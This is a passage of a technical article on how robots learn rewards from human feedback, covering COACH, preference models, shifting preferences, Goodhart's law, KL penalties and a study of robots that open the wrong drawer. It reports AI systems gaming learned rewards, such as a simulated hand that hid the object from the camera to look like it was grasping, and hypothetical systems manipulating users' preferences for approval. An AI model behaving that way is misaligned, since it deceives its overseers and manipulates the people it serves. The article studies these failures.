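Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return the learner can expect if it takes action $a$ now and then follows its usual policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return it can expect if it follows $\pi$ throughout. As the learner adopts an action, the action becomes part of its usual behavior, so the action's advantage, $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, shrinks to 0 and the teacher's praise for it fades.

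Suppose the owner values a cup dropped onto the shelf at 0, a cup set down gently at 6, and a cup set down gently with its handle pointing left at 10. If the owner's feedback equals the advantage, it depends on the robot's usual behavior as follows.

| What the robot usually does | Feedback for dropping the cup | Feedback for setting it down | Feedback for setting it down, handle left |
|---|---|---|---|
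| Drops the cup | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Sets it down | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| Sets it down, handle left | −10 | −4 | 0 |

The robot begins by dropping cups. Then it sets one down, gets +6, and makes this a habit. Later it happens to leave a handle pointing left and gets +4. The owner then goes to work. A frozen model that fits both responses perfectly gives 6 to setting a cup down and 4 to setting it down with the handle left, so a TAMER robot will stop leaving the handles pointing left. The model is out of date because it compares a score from the first row with a score from the second, even though the owner's wishes haven't changed and neither response was a mistake.

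An owner at home would soon correct this. Counting the owner's silences as 0 wouldn't reliably correct it, because the owner would also go silent about left-pointing handles once they became normal, and their score would fall too.

### COACH and the cost of having no model

MacGlashan and colleagues designed a learning method around this idea and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. COACH doesn't learn a reward model. It uses each piece of feedback $f$ to adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly:

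$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Changing the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(s,a)$ makes action $a$ more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. In the dish example, +6 moves the robot toward setting cups down, and +4 then moves it toward turning the handles left, without COACH comparing the two numbers. If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change would improve. But a trainer can't look inside the robot and has to estimate its policy by watching it.

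One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviors, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. TAMER also tended to forget what it had learned. In one test, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, then later gave it a single reward for staying still again. The robot drove off because TAMER had treated the smaller reward as a new, lower estimate of how good staying still was, which put it below driving forward. With COACH, any reward for staying still strengthens the behavior. These were demonstrations by an expert with one robot, so they illustrate the difference but are weak evidence of its size.

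*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learning from raw images in the game Minecraft. Neither version can stand in for an absent teacher, because the robot stops learning when its owner leaves and the feedback stops. The robot still handles mugs well, but it has nothing to score its first attempts with a wine glass.

### What a comparison expresses

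Comparisons should suffer less from this problem, because the owner judges both attempts at the same time. In every row of the table, setting a cup down with its handle to the left scores 4 more than just setting it down, so the owner should prefer it whatever the robot's habits are. But engineers still need a theory of how people choose, and they disagree about which is right.

The usual theory, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, is that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. The alternative is that they prefer the clip with less regret, which measures how far the robot fell short of the best it could have done. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

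$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where $R$ is the total reward during the clip and $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward obtainable from state $s$ onward.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 for every step and starts six steps from the shelf, so the best total it can get is −6. In one clip it takes two steps toward the shelf, which leaves four to go. It can still finish with −6, so its regret is 0. In the other clip it takes two steps away, which leaves eight to go. The best it can now finish with is −10, so its regret is 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual theory predicts that people will choose between them at random. If regret replaces total reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, the prediction is that 98% will choose the first clip, which seems much closer to what people would do.

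*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* cites earlier work by Knox and colleagues in which regret fitted real human choices better than total reward did. It offers an explanation for why systems built on total reward still work so well. If people choose by regret, such a system is learning optimal advantages instead of rewards. If it learned them perfectly, using them as rewards would do no harm, because the highest advantage in every state is 0 and the robot would gain nothing by going in circles.

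Learned scores are not perfect, so the best action may score slightly above or below 0. The paper's experiments compared robots that added up the learned scores with robots that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. Whether a robot that adds up scores will stall or rush to finish depends on the sign of the most rewarding loop, and that sign predicted which robot would do better in 73 of the 75 cases. Training on clips that continue past the end of the task, with no further reward, brought the best scores closer to 0 but didn't remove the problem. A program generated all the choices by following the regret formula, so the experiments test the consequences of the theory, not whether people obey it.

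COACH and the regret theory both treat feedback as a comparison with a standard. COACH uses the robot's current behavior, which changes as the robot learns. The regret theory uses the best possible behavior, which doesn't change as the robot improves but can change when the kitchen does. If a new table blocks the usual route to the cupboard, a detour that once deserved a low score becomes the best choice. Optimal advantages learned before the table arrived would still give the detour a low score.

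### When the teacher is wrong about the world

The regret theory also assumes that people know what the best behavior is. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people often don't, and that one reason to build AI systems is to help people with decisions they can't make well themselves.

Suppose the owner wrongly believes the utility room has a second door leading to the cupboard, and so prefers a clip in which the robot carries a cup toward the utility room. The robot knows the room is a dead end. If it assumes the owner knows this too, it can explain the choice only by concluding that the owner wants cups in the utility room. The total-reward theory leads to much the same mistake because it ignores beliefs about what happens after the clip.

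Marklund and Van Roy propose that people choose by bootstrapped return, which is the reward during the clip plus the person's own estimate of the reward still to come:

$$R + V(s_{\text{end}})$$

$V$ can be wrong, unlike $V^*$ in the regret formula. The learning system fits the reward and $V$ separately, so it can attribute the owner's liking for the utility room to a mistaken $V$. The robot then discards $V$, keeps the reward and plans with its own knowledge of the house. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain assumptions, the recovered reward matches the person's goals. In simulations, their method recovered such a reward from choices based on false beliefs.

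One of those assumptions is that the person thinks the events in a clip have only a temporary effect on the future. This is reasonable when a robot takes a wrong turn, but not when it smashes a glass, because the owner knows the damage is permanent. The theory also can't correct for the person's mistakes about what happened in the clip. If the owner didn't see the crack in a cup, the fitted reward may be high for shelving cracked cups.

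### Preferences that really change

The discussion so far assumes that the owner's wishes stay the same. People do change their minds, but there is little evidence on how their wishes change while they live with a robot. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that most studies in public places look at single encounters or pool different users, and few follow the same people across repeated encounters.

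Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, did follow the same people. Six blind participants walked through a museum with a guide robot once a week for three weeks. When something blocked the way, they could speak to the people nearby or press a button to have the robot do it. Three participants left most or all of this talking to the robot from the start. The other three changed considerably:

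| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| P5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| P6 | 0% | 20% | 54.5% |

A model trained on the first week's choices would have served these three people badly, and one trained on two weeks of choices would still have been wrong about P1 and P6. But the routes, obstacles and crowds also differed from week to week, and the participants were still learning how the robot behaved. Another participant said she first thought she should speak for herself, then noticed that people paid more attention to the robot. She seems to have changed her beliefs about bystanders, not what she wanted from them.

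The remaining evidence is more limited or less direct. *Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?* (2026) reports that most of a single runner's ratings of a running robot stayed fairly stable over repeated sessions. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that deliberately change people's behavior, such as a car that nudges into a lane to make a driver yield. In studies with 11 and 20 people, existing methods worked for the first few encounters, but then people learned to avoid or ignore the robot. The paper's own method kept its influence better over more than 25 encounters. Yielding is a change of strategy, though, and the driver may still dislike being cut off.

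There is more direct evidence that chatbots can change what people want. In experiments described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. They chose immediately after sharing, so the effect may not have lasted. Whether a household robot has similar effects is unknown.

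### Whose preference counts

If an owner's wishes change, somebody has to decide whether the robot should follow the old wishes or the new ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food.

The earlier preference has the advantage that Alice formed it before the assistant could influence her, and she meant it to hold when she was tempted. But a system that always followed it would never let her change her mind for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also show that ignoring later preferences doesn't stop a system from influencing people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant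 that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

The argument for following a person's current preference is that whoever is living through a moment should be the one to judge it. Carroll and colleagues put TAMER among the methods that do this. But such a system may get more approval by changing the person. In another of their examples, Bob hates being shown conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and the system gains 100 points each time after that. Over three or more rounds, a system that maximizes total approval will convert him. A dish robot that planned months ahead might likewise learn that owners who complain about cup handles eventually give up, and that ignoring them until then is easier than turning the handles.

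TAMER's discount factor of 0 removes the incentive to accept disapproval now for approval later. It doesn't remove the incentive to influence people when doing so brings an immediate reward. Carroll and colleagues mention clickbait, which gets an immediate click but makes users trust the recommendations less afterward.

A third possibility is to let people judge everything in retrospect, when they know most about how it turned out. Carroll and colleagues consider this even riskier, because a system that has changed someone's views is then judged only by those new views. They also propose a cautious rule that allows a system to do only what every version of the person would find at least as good as its doing nothing. In Bob's case, the rule permits only doing nothing. They compared eight such rules and found that each either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious to be useful.

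When a robot puts away dishes, it should usually follow the owner's later preference. The owner has to live with the cupboard, has more experience of it by then, and can easily change back. The case for the later preference is weaker if the robot wore the owner down, or if the owner, like Alice, made the earlier request to bind their later self. Button presses don't record whether either of these happened. A frozen reward model always reflects the earlier preference because the presses stopped before the owner's preference changed.

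## Why pursuing a learned reward can lead away from what people want

A frozen reward model can become a worse guide as the robot trains on it, even if the owner's wishes never change. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compares it to exams. Results normally reflect what students know, but students with a strong enough incentive may cheat or find other ways to raise their marks without learning more. A robot doesn't need to intend to cheat, because training makes high-scoring behavior more common whatever the reason for the score.

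### Situations nobody judged

Training takes the robot into states that the owner never judged, and *GIFT* (2026) warns that a learned reward may give such states arbitrary or misleading values. Even if the errors are arbitrary, with some scores too low and others too high, training steers the policy toward high scores, so the robot tends to end up in states whose scores are too high.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example, using a simulated robot arm that feeds a person with a spoon. In most of the recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction nearly always brought it closer. The model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the model's score keeps rising even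 though the spoon is getting further away. The trained robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head and sometimes behind it.

A larger reward model may not help, because it can fit the training data better but extrapolate worse. Tien and colleagues measured the gap between learned and true rewards on a scale where 0 means they are equivalent. A larger network had a smaller gap than a smaller one on situations in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but a larger gap on situations that the trained policies reached (0.707 against 0.598).

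### Cues that merely accompany success

A reward model can also learn to reward something that tends to accompany success but doesn't cause it. Researchers call this causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a related example from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent can learn to run right rather than get the coin, and the two behaviors would look the same during training.

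Tien and colleagues tested how often this happens in three simulated tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they recorded 324 attempts by a skilled policy, replacing some or all of its actions with random ones to make it clumsier. A program then compared all 52,326 pairs of attempts for each task and always preferred the attempt with the higher true reward. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons and tested it on pairs from 60 other attempts. Finally, they trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward, with three runs of each.

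| Task | New comparisons the model predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the unsuccessful policies higher totals than the successful ones (45.0 versus 3.4 in the reaching task). Training had therefore found behavior that scored well, and the fault lay in the reward.

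The robot in the reaching task folded its arm and spun. In the recorded attempts, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards, so the reward model learned to add a small bonus for speed. The bonus hardly affected its predictions for ordinary attempts, but a spinning arm moves so fast that the bonus outweighed everything else. Performance improved greatly when the researchers stopped giving the model joint angles, joint speeds and other measurements that had no effect on the true reward. This fix didn't work for the feeding task, because the misleading measurement there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the model needs.

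Information missing from the robot's sensors caused a different problem. When Tien and colleagues hid the measurements that showed where the food was, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward. The robot could therefore do the task without seeing the food, but the reward model couldn't learn what the task was. Similarly, a dish robot's owner may judge its work by the clink of a cup, which the robot can't detect if it has only a camera.

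Simulated mistakes in the comparisons worsened the problem, and a reward model's accuracy did not reliably show how good the resulting policy would be. Some models that predicted 99.5% of held-out comparisons correctly produced worse policies than models that predicted 98.5%. In a preliminary test, the researchers also added comparisons of the latest policy's attempts over 50 rounds, but the resulting policies still performed poorly.

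These experiments used small networks that read lists of measurements, not camera images, and no person made the comparisons. The problem also isn't universal, since simple goals leave fewer opportunities for confusion. In a simulated running task whose true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, the models trained on more comparisons roughly agreed with the true reward.

### Selecting for errors

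Suppose now that the model was trained on every kind of situation and relies on the right cues, but its scores still contain random errors. The dish robot tries to shelve a cup 100 times and keeps the attempt with the highest score. Each score is the attempt's true value plus an error. The true values and errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1.

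The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normally distributed numbers is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is about 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the true value to expect behind a given score. When both means are 0, it is

$$E[V \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)}$$

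where $V$ is the true value, $X$ is the error and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The two variances are equal here, so the expected true value is half the score, or about 1.8. The winning attempt came first partly because it was good and partly because the model overrated it. The robot still gained from choosing it, since an average attempt is worth 0, but a judge who made no errors would have picked an attempt worth about 2.5.

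With 10,000 attempts, the best score would be about 5.4 and its expected true value about 2.7. Searching harder widens the gap between the score and the true value, but still improves the result. Gao and colleagues point out that errors of this kind can't by themselves lower true performance.

Errors in the learned reward can nearly halt a robot's progress, because its attempts become more alike as it improves. If the standard deviation of the attempts' true values shrinks to 0.3 while that of the errors stays at 1, only about 8% of a high score reflects real quality, and training mostly selects for errors from then on.

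Rare, very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose glare on the camera lens adds 20 points to the score of one attempt in 1,000, however good it is. In a batch of 100 this rarely happens, so the expected true value of the winner falls only from about 1.8 to 1.6. In a batch of 1,000, glare will probably affect at least one attempt, which will win even if it is mediocre. The winner's expected true value falls from about 2.3 to 1.0, so the larger batch gives a worse result than the smaller one.

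Errors have a heavy tail if the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger. A longer search then keeps finding bigger errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of attempts above a score threshold falls back to the average for all attempts as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent but have light enough tails, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises without limit.

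Limiting the range of scores prevents infinite errors, a remedy Kwa and colleagues mention. RoboReward, for example, only gives scores from 1 to 5. But a model with such a limit can still mislead a robot by giving a bad attempt a 5.

### A hand that only appeared to grasp

People's judgments can also be wrong, and a model that predicts them perfectly will make the same mistakes. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. People judged its attempts from video, and the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it.

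More feedback of the same kind would not have helped, because people were approving the trick. The developers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. In a kitchen, a second camera might also let people judge depth.

A frozen model makes such a mistake harder to correct. An owner who is at home may walk around the robot and notice the empty gripper, but a model trained on judgments from one viewpoint will probably keep giving the trick a high reward.

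### The curve that rises and then falls

Overoptimization means training a policy so hard on a learned reward that its score keeps rising while the outcome people wanted stalls or gets worse. The standard measurements come from language models. Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a large reward model and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a language model against each one and tracked the gold score.

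To measure how far a policy had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

Here $\pi_0(a)$ is the starting policy's probability of choosing action $a$, and $\pi(a)$ is the new policy's. Suppose the dish robot starts by gripping 90% of cups around the middle and 10% by the rim. A policy that uses each grip half the time has a divergence of 0.51 from the starting policy, and one that always grips the rim has a divergence of 2.30. If the new policy sometimes takes an action that the starting policy never takes, the divergence is infinite.

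Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to the gold score when they chose the best of many responses and another when they used reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best}} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant $\alpha$ reflects the early gains, and $\beta$ determines how soon the losses catch up. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the first curve peaks when $d$ is 5 and is back to zero when $d$ is 10. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

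They attribute the eventual decline mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and continue to reward length after it has stopped helping. They also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, collecting fresh feedback from people at intervals during training reduces the losses that $\beta$ describes but doesn't change $\alpha$, which reflects selection for random errors. So fresh feedback should help most with unfamiliar situations.

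*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that the second formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If this relationship held exactly, going from 700 comparisons to 7,000 would raise the peak gain by only about 16%. The researchers recommend letting the policy's distance from its starting point grow only with that logarithm.

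The pattern also appears outside language. Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small simulated environments, such as grids and branching paths, with proxy rewards that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. Performance measured by the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the tests. The falls were less severe when the agents were short-sighted, which supports the earlier advice to use a low discount factor with a frozen model of approval.

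For robots, the evidence supports the warning better than it supports the formulas. The failures that Tien and colleagues found show the same pattern of high predicted reward and low true reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports that using vision-language models as robot reward models without adapting them can cause severe reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward. But the constants in the formulas come from text, where a reward model scores a whole response once. A robot takes many steps, each of which changes what it can do next, so an engineer can't use those constants to decide when to stop training it. Overall success may also rise while the robot acts on the wrong object more often, and a single performance curve may not reveal this problem.

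### Why a small average error is no guarantee

Developers often judge a reward model by its average error on recorded attempts. Luo and colleagues cite a result from *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) that low prediction error does not ensure low regret after optimization. Regret is how much less true reward the trained policy earns than the best possible policy.

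A reward model can score nearly every attempt correctly and still give its highest score to a failure. Suppose a robot that puts away dishes has 10,000 recorded attempts at shelving a cup. In 1,000 of them it shelves the cup properly, which is worth 1. In 8,999 it fails without doing any damage, which is worth 0. In the remaining attempt it throws the cup onto the shelf and breaks it, which is also worth 0. The reward model scores every attempt correctly except the throw, which it gives a 2.

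The reward model's average error is 0.0002, which would look excellent on a test. But a policy that maximizes the score will throw every cup, so its regret is 1, the largest possible in this example. If throws had been ten times rarer in the recordings, the average error would have been ten times smaller, but the policy would still throw every cup. However strict a limit developers set on the average error, a reward model can meet it and still ruin the policy by misjudging a sufficiently rare behavior.

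A limit on the largest error in the learned reward would also limit the regret. If no behavior's score is wrong by more than 0.1, the regret can't exceed 0.2, because the best behavior's score is at most 0.1 too low and the chosen one's is at most 0.1 too high. But nobody can check every behavior a robot might discover to confirm that such a limit holds.

Other guarantees need different conditions. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues for reward models that add up weighted features. It shows that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail, but one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data cover the relevant behavior well enough. In the example, a pessimistic model would give the throw a lower reward because the data included only one throw. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training early that provably prevents a fall in true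 performance, given a limit on how much the learned and true rewards can differ. An owner who doesn't know that limit can't apply the rule safely, and a cautious guess may end training while the robot is still improving. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise judges learned rewards by the true reward the resulting policy earns, as well as by prediction error.

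### Penalizing distance from the starting policy

The usual precaution in language-model training is a KL penalty, which makes it costly for the policy to move away from its starting behavior. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy then maximizes

$$E_{\pi}[\hat{r}] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the learned reward and $\tau$ (tau) sets the strength of the penalty. The purpose is to keep the policy close to behavior on which the reward model is reasonably reliable.

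Suppose the dish robot's starting policy matches the behavior in the 10,000 recordings. The table shows the best policy for different penalties, calculated with the exponential formula in the next section.

| Penalty strength τ | KL divergence | Average score from the model | Cups shelved properly | Cups thrown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 45% | 0.3% |
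| 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.07 | 83% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 1.96 | 4% | 96% |

A strong penalty prevents most throws but also reduces proper shelving. Relaxing it helps at first, but relaxing it too far makes throwing the main behavior. The model's average score keeps rising down the table, so someone has to check what happened to the cups to tell which penalty is best.

The penalty may simply stop training from going too far. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it affected the gold score much as stopping early did, and it did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

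A KL penalty works best against errors that are rare under the starting policy and limited in size. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, relaxing the penalty can raise true performance without limit. They add that real errors probably aren't independent.

When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous score while staying close to the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error worth 1,000 points. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds about 1 point to the average score, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006. If the error is worth a million points and its starting chance is one in a trillion, the same gain requires a divergence of only about 0.00001. As the errors get larger, the KL penalty becomes almost irrelevant. Tests by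 Kwa and colleagues on two language reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, which is mildly reassuring, but they did not test robot reward models.

KL divergence also measures how much the probabilities of actions change, not how much harm those changes cause. Gao and colleagues note that a very small, well-aimed change could alter behavior substantially. For a robot handling wine glasses, closing the gripper slightly harder might be such a change. The penalty doesn't correct people's misjudgments either, so it would not by itself have exposed the hand in front of the camera.

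Tien and colleagues tried a related penalty, which discouraged the policy from straying from the reward model's training data. A second network, trained in advance and then frozen, estimated how far the policy had strayed. At the four penalty strengths they tried, performance got even worse. The policy apparently learned to exploit the second network's errors as well.

Finally, a KL penalty gives little protection against a mistake that the starting policy already makes often. If a tenth of the dish robot's original attempts had been throws, a penalty of 0.5 would have let throws rise to 78%, rather than keeping them to 0.3% as in the table. Luo and colleagues found that robot policies that had learned to open the wrong drawer more often were about as far from their starting policy as policies trained on rewards that did not encourage this mistake.

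## How robots came to act on the wrong object while success rates rose

Overoptimization is easiest to notice when it lowers the success rate. In October 2026, Luo and colleagues described a failure that doesn't show up in success rates. They trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's scores as the reward. The robots opened the middle drawer more often after training, but their rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by about the same amount.

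In a wrong-object failure, the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name and leaves the requested task undone. Researchers already knew that reward models could overrate such attempts. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), which presents a competing reward model, describes a robot that was told to put an onion in a pot but moved an egg instead. The correct score was 1 out of 5, but the two RoboReward models gave the attempt a 4 and a 5. The new finding was that training can make these failures more common while the usual checks look good.

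### Drawers, cubes and a control

In the drawer task, an attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 millimeters open. The upper drawer starts partly open, and an attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls that drawer out more than 20 millimeters further without completing the task. In a second task, the robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or a slightly different red.

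Both tasks run in a physics simulator that records where every drawer and cube is. Luo and colleagues used those records to label each attempt, while the reward models received only camera images and the instruction. Robometer scored eight images from each attempt, and its estimated probability of success at the last image became the reward for the whole attempt. The larger RoboReward model, RoboReward-8B, scored the same eight images, and both reward models stayed frozen.

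The robots used diffusion policies, neural networks that start from random noise and refine it in steps into a short sequence of movements. The main starting policy had learned from demonstrations, without any learned reward. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and acted on the wrong drawer in 14.1%. After training, each new policy was tested under the same 512 conditions.

The control runs used the same starting policy, training method and number of attempts, but their reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. If the training method or the cabinet layout had caused the wrong-object failures, those failures should have risen in the control runs too.

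### Both outcomes rose

The table gives the change in each outcome after training, in percentage points.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B's score | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True task completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success and wrong-object failures both rose in all five Robometer runs. The wrong-object failure rate was 9.2 percentage points higher than in the control runs (95% interval about 5 to 13), and three more runs with each of the two rewards gave a similar result. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by more than half, to about 27%, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer about 25% of the time, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

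These figures leave out attempts in which the robot opened both drawers, because those count as successes. With them included, the share of all attempts in which the robot pulled the upper drawer open rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and by 5.0 points with true completion.

The published method combines a penalty for every step with Robometer's progress score, and treats the task as finished once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of failures involving the wrong object passed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes. Robometer gave no false success signals in its developers' bowl test, but that reliability did not carry over to the drawers.

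In a second study, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training to find out where the new outcomes came from. This study used a different cabinet layout and a policy that had already trained on both reward models. Across five Robometer runs, 302 attempts that had failed in some way other than acting on the wrong object became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training had mostly made the policy competent in attempts it used to fumble, but in some of these it opened the wrong drawer.

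The result also appeared on a physical robot arm. Luo and colleagues built a cabinet to match the simulated one and ran the policies on it without further training, with 120 trials for the starting policy and 120 for each reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer and to 10.0% with true completion. All three Robometer policies made this mistake more often than any of the three control policies. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion, but with so few trials, either rise could be due to chance.

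### Why the reward model looked accurate

A common measure of a reward model is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect model gets 1, and random scoring gives about 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts at the drawer task, Robometer got a respectable 0.850.

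That figure combines two kinds of failure. Of the 424 failed attempts, 352 were fumbles of various sorts, and Robometer's AUROC for successes against these was 0.914. For successes against the 72 wrong-object failures it was only 0.539, barely better than chance. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

$$\frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 + \frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 \approx 0.850$$

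Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. In the second drawer study, it usually did rank wrong-object failures above successes, with an AUROC of 0.372 for that comparison, yet its overall AUROC was 0.813.

Luo and colleagues then had Robometer score the same images with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average score fell to between 0.01 and 0.02 for every kind of attempt, so the model could distinguish opening a drawer from a different task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the top drawer should have scored best, but they averaged 0.60, while attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake by a smaller margin, scoring 4.83 for the top drawer and 4.91 for the middle one on its five-point scale. Both models' scores depended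 on the kind of action but not reliably on which drawer the instruction named.

Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, and *Robometer* reports that the model picked the video that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time. But two videos of different tasks usually differ in several ways, and about half of the training pairs came from different datasets, so a model can often choose correctly without identifying which of two similar drawers the instruction refers to. Luo and colleagues recommend adding harder training examples, in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

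Other reward models have related weaknesses. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 systems for scoring robot behavior on 1,117 videos of real robots. When a robot undid progress by putting something in the wrong place, no specialized reward model lowered its score more than half the time. General-purpose vision-language models detected dropped objects much more readily than wrong placements. Liang and colleagues explain that a drop looks like a setback, while a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction. However, Robometer was among the better models at giving low final scores to failures in which the robot violated part of the instruction or moved without achieving anything, so its performance on the drawer task may be unusually poor.

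### How training reweights attempts

Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-object failures on average, at 0.64 and 0.61. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows why training can still make both outcomes more common.

Let $p_0(i)$ be the starting policy's probability of producing attempt $i$, $p(i)$ the new policy's probability and $r_i$ the attempt's reward. With a penalty weight of $\tau$, the penalized objective from the previous section becomes

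$$\sum_i p(i)\,r_i - \tau \sum_i p(i) \ln\frac{p(i)}{p_0(i)}$$

Moving a tiny amount of probability $\varepsilon$ from attempt $j$ to attempt $i$ raises the average reward by $\varepsilon(r_i - r_j)$. It raises the penalty by

$$\varepsilon\tau\left[\ln\frac{p(i)}{p_0(i)} - \ln\frac{p(j)}{p_0(j)}\right]$$

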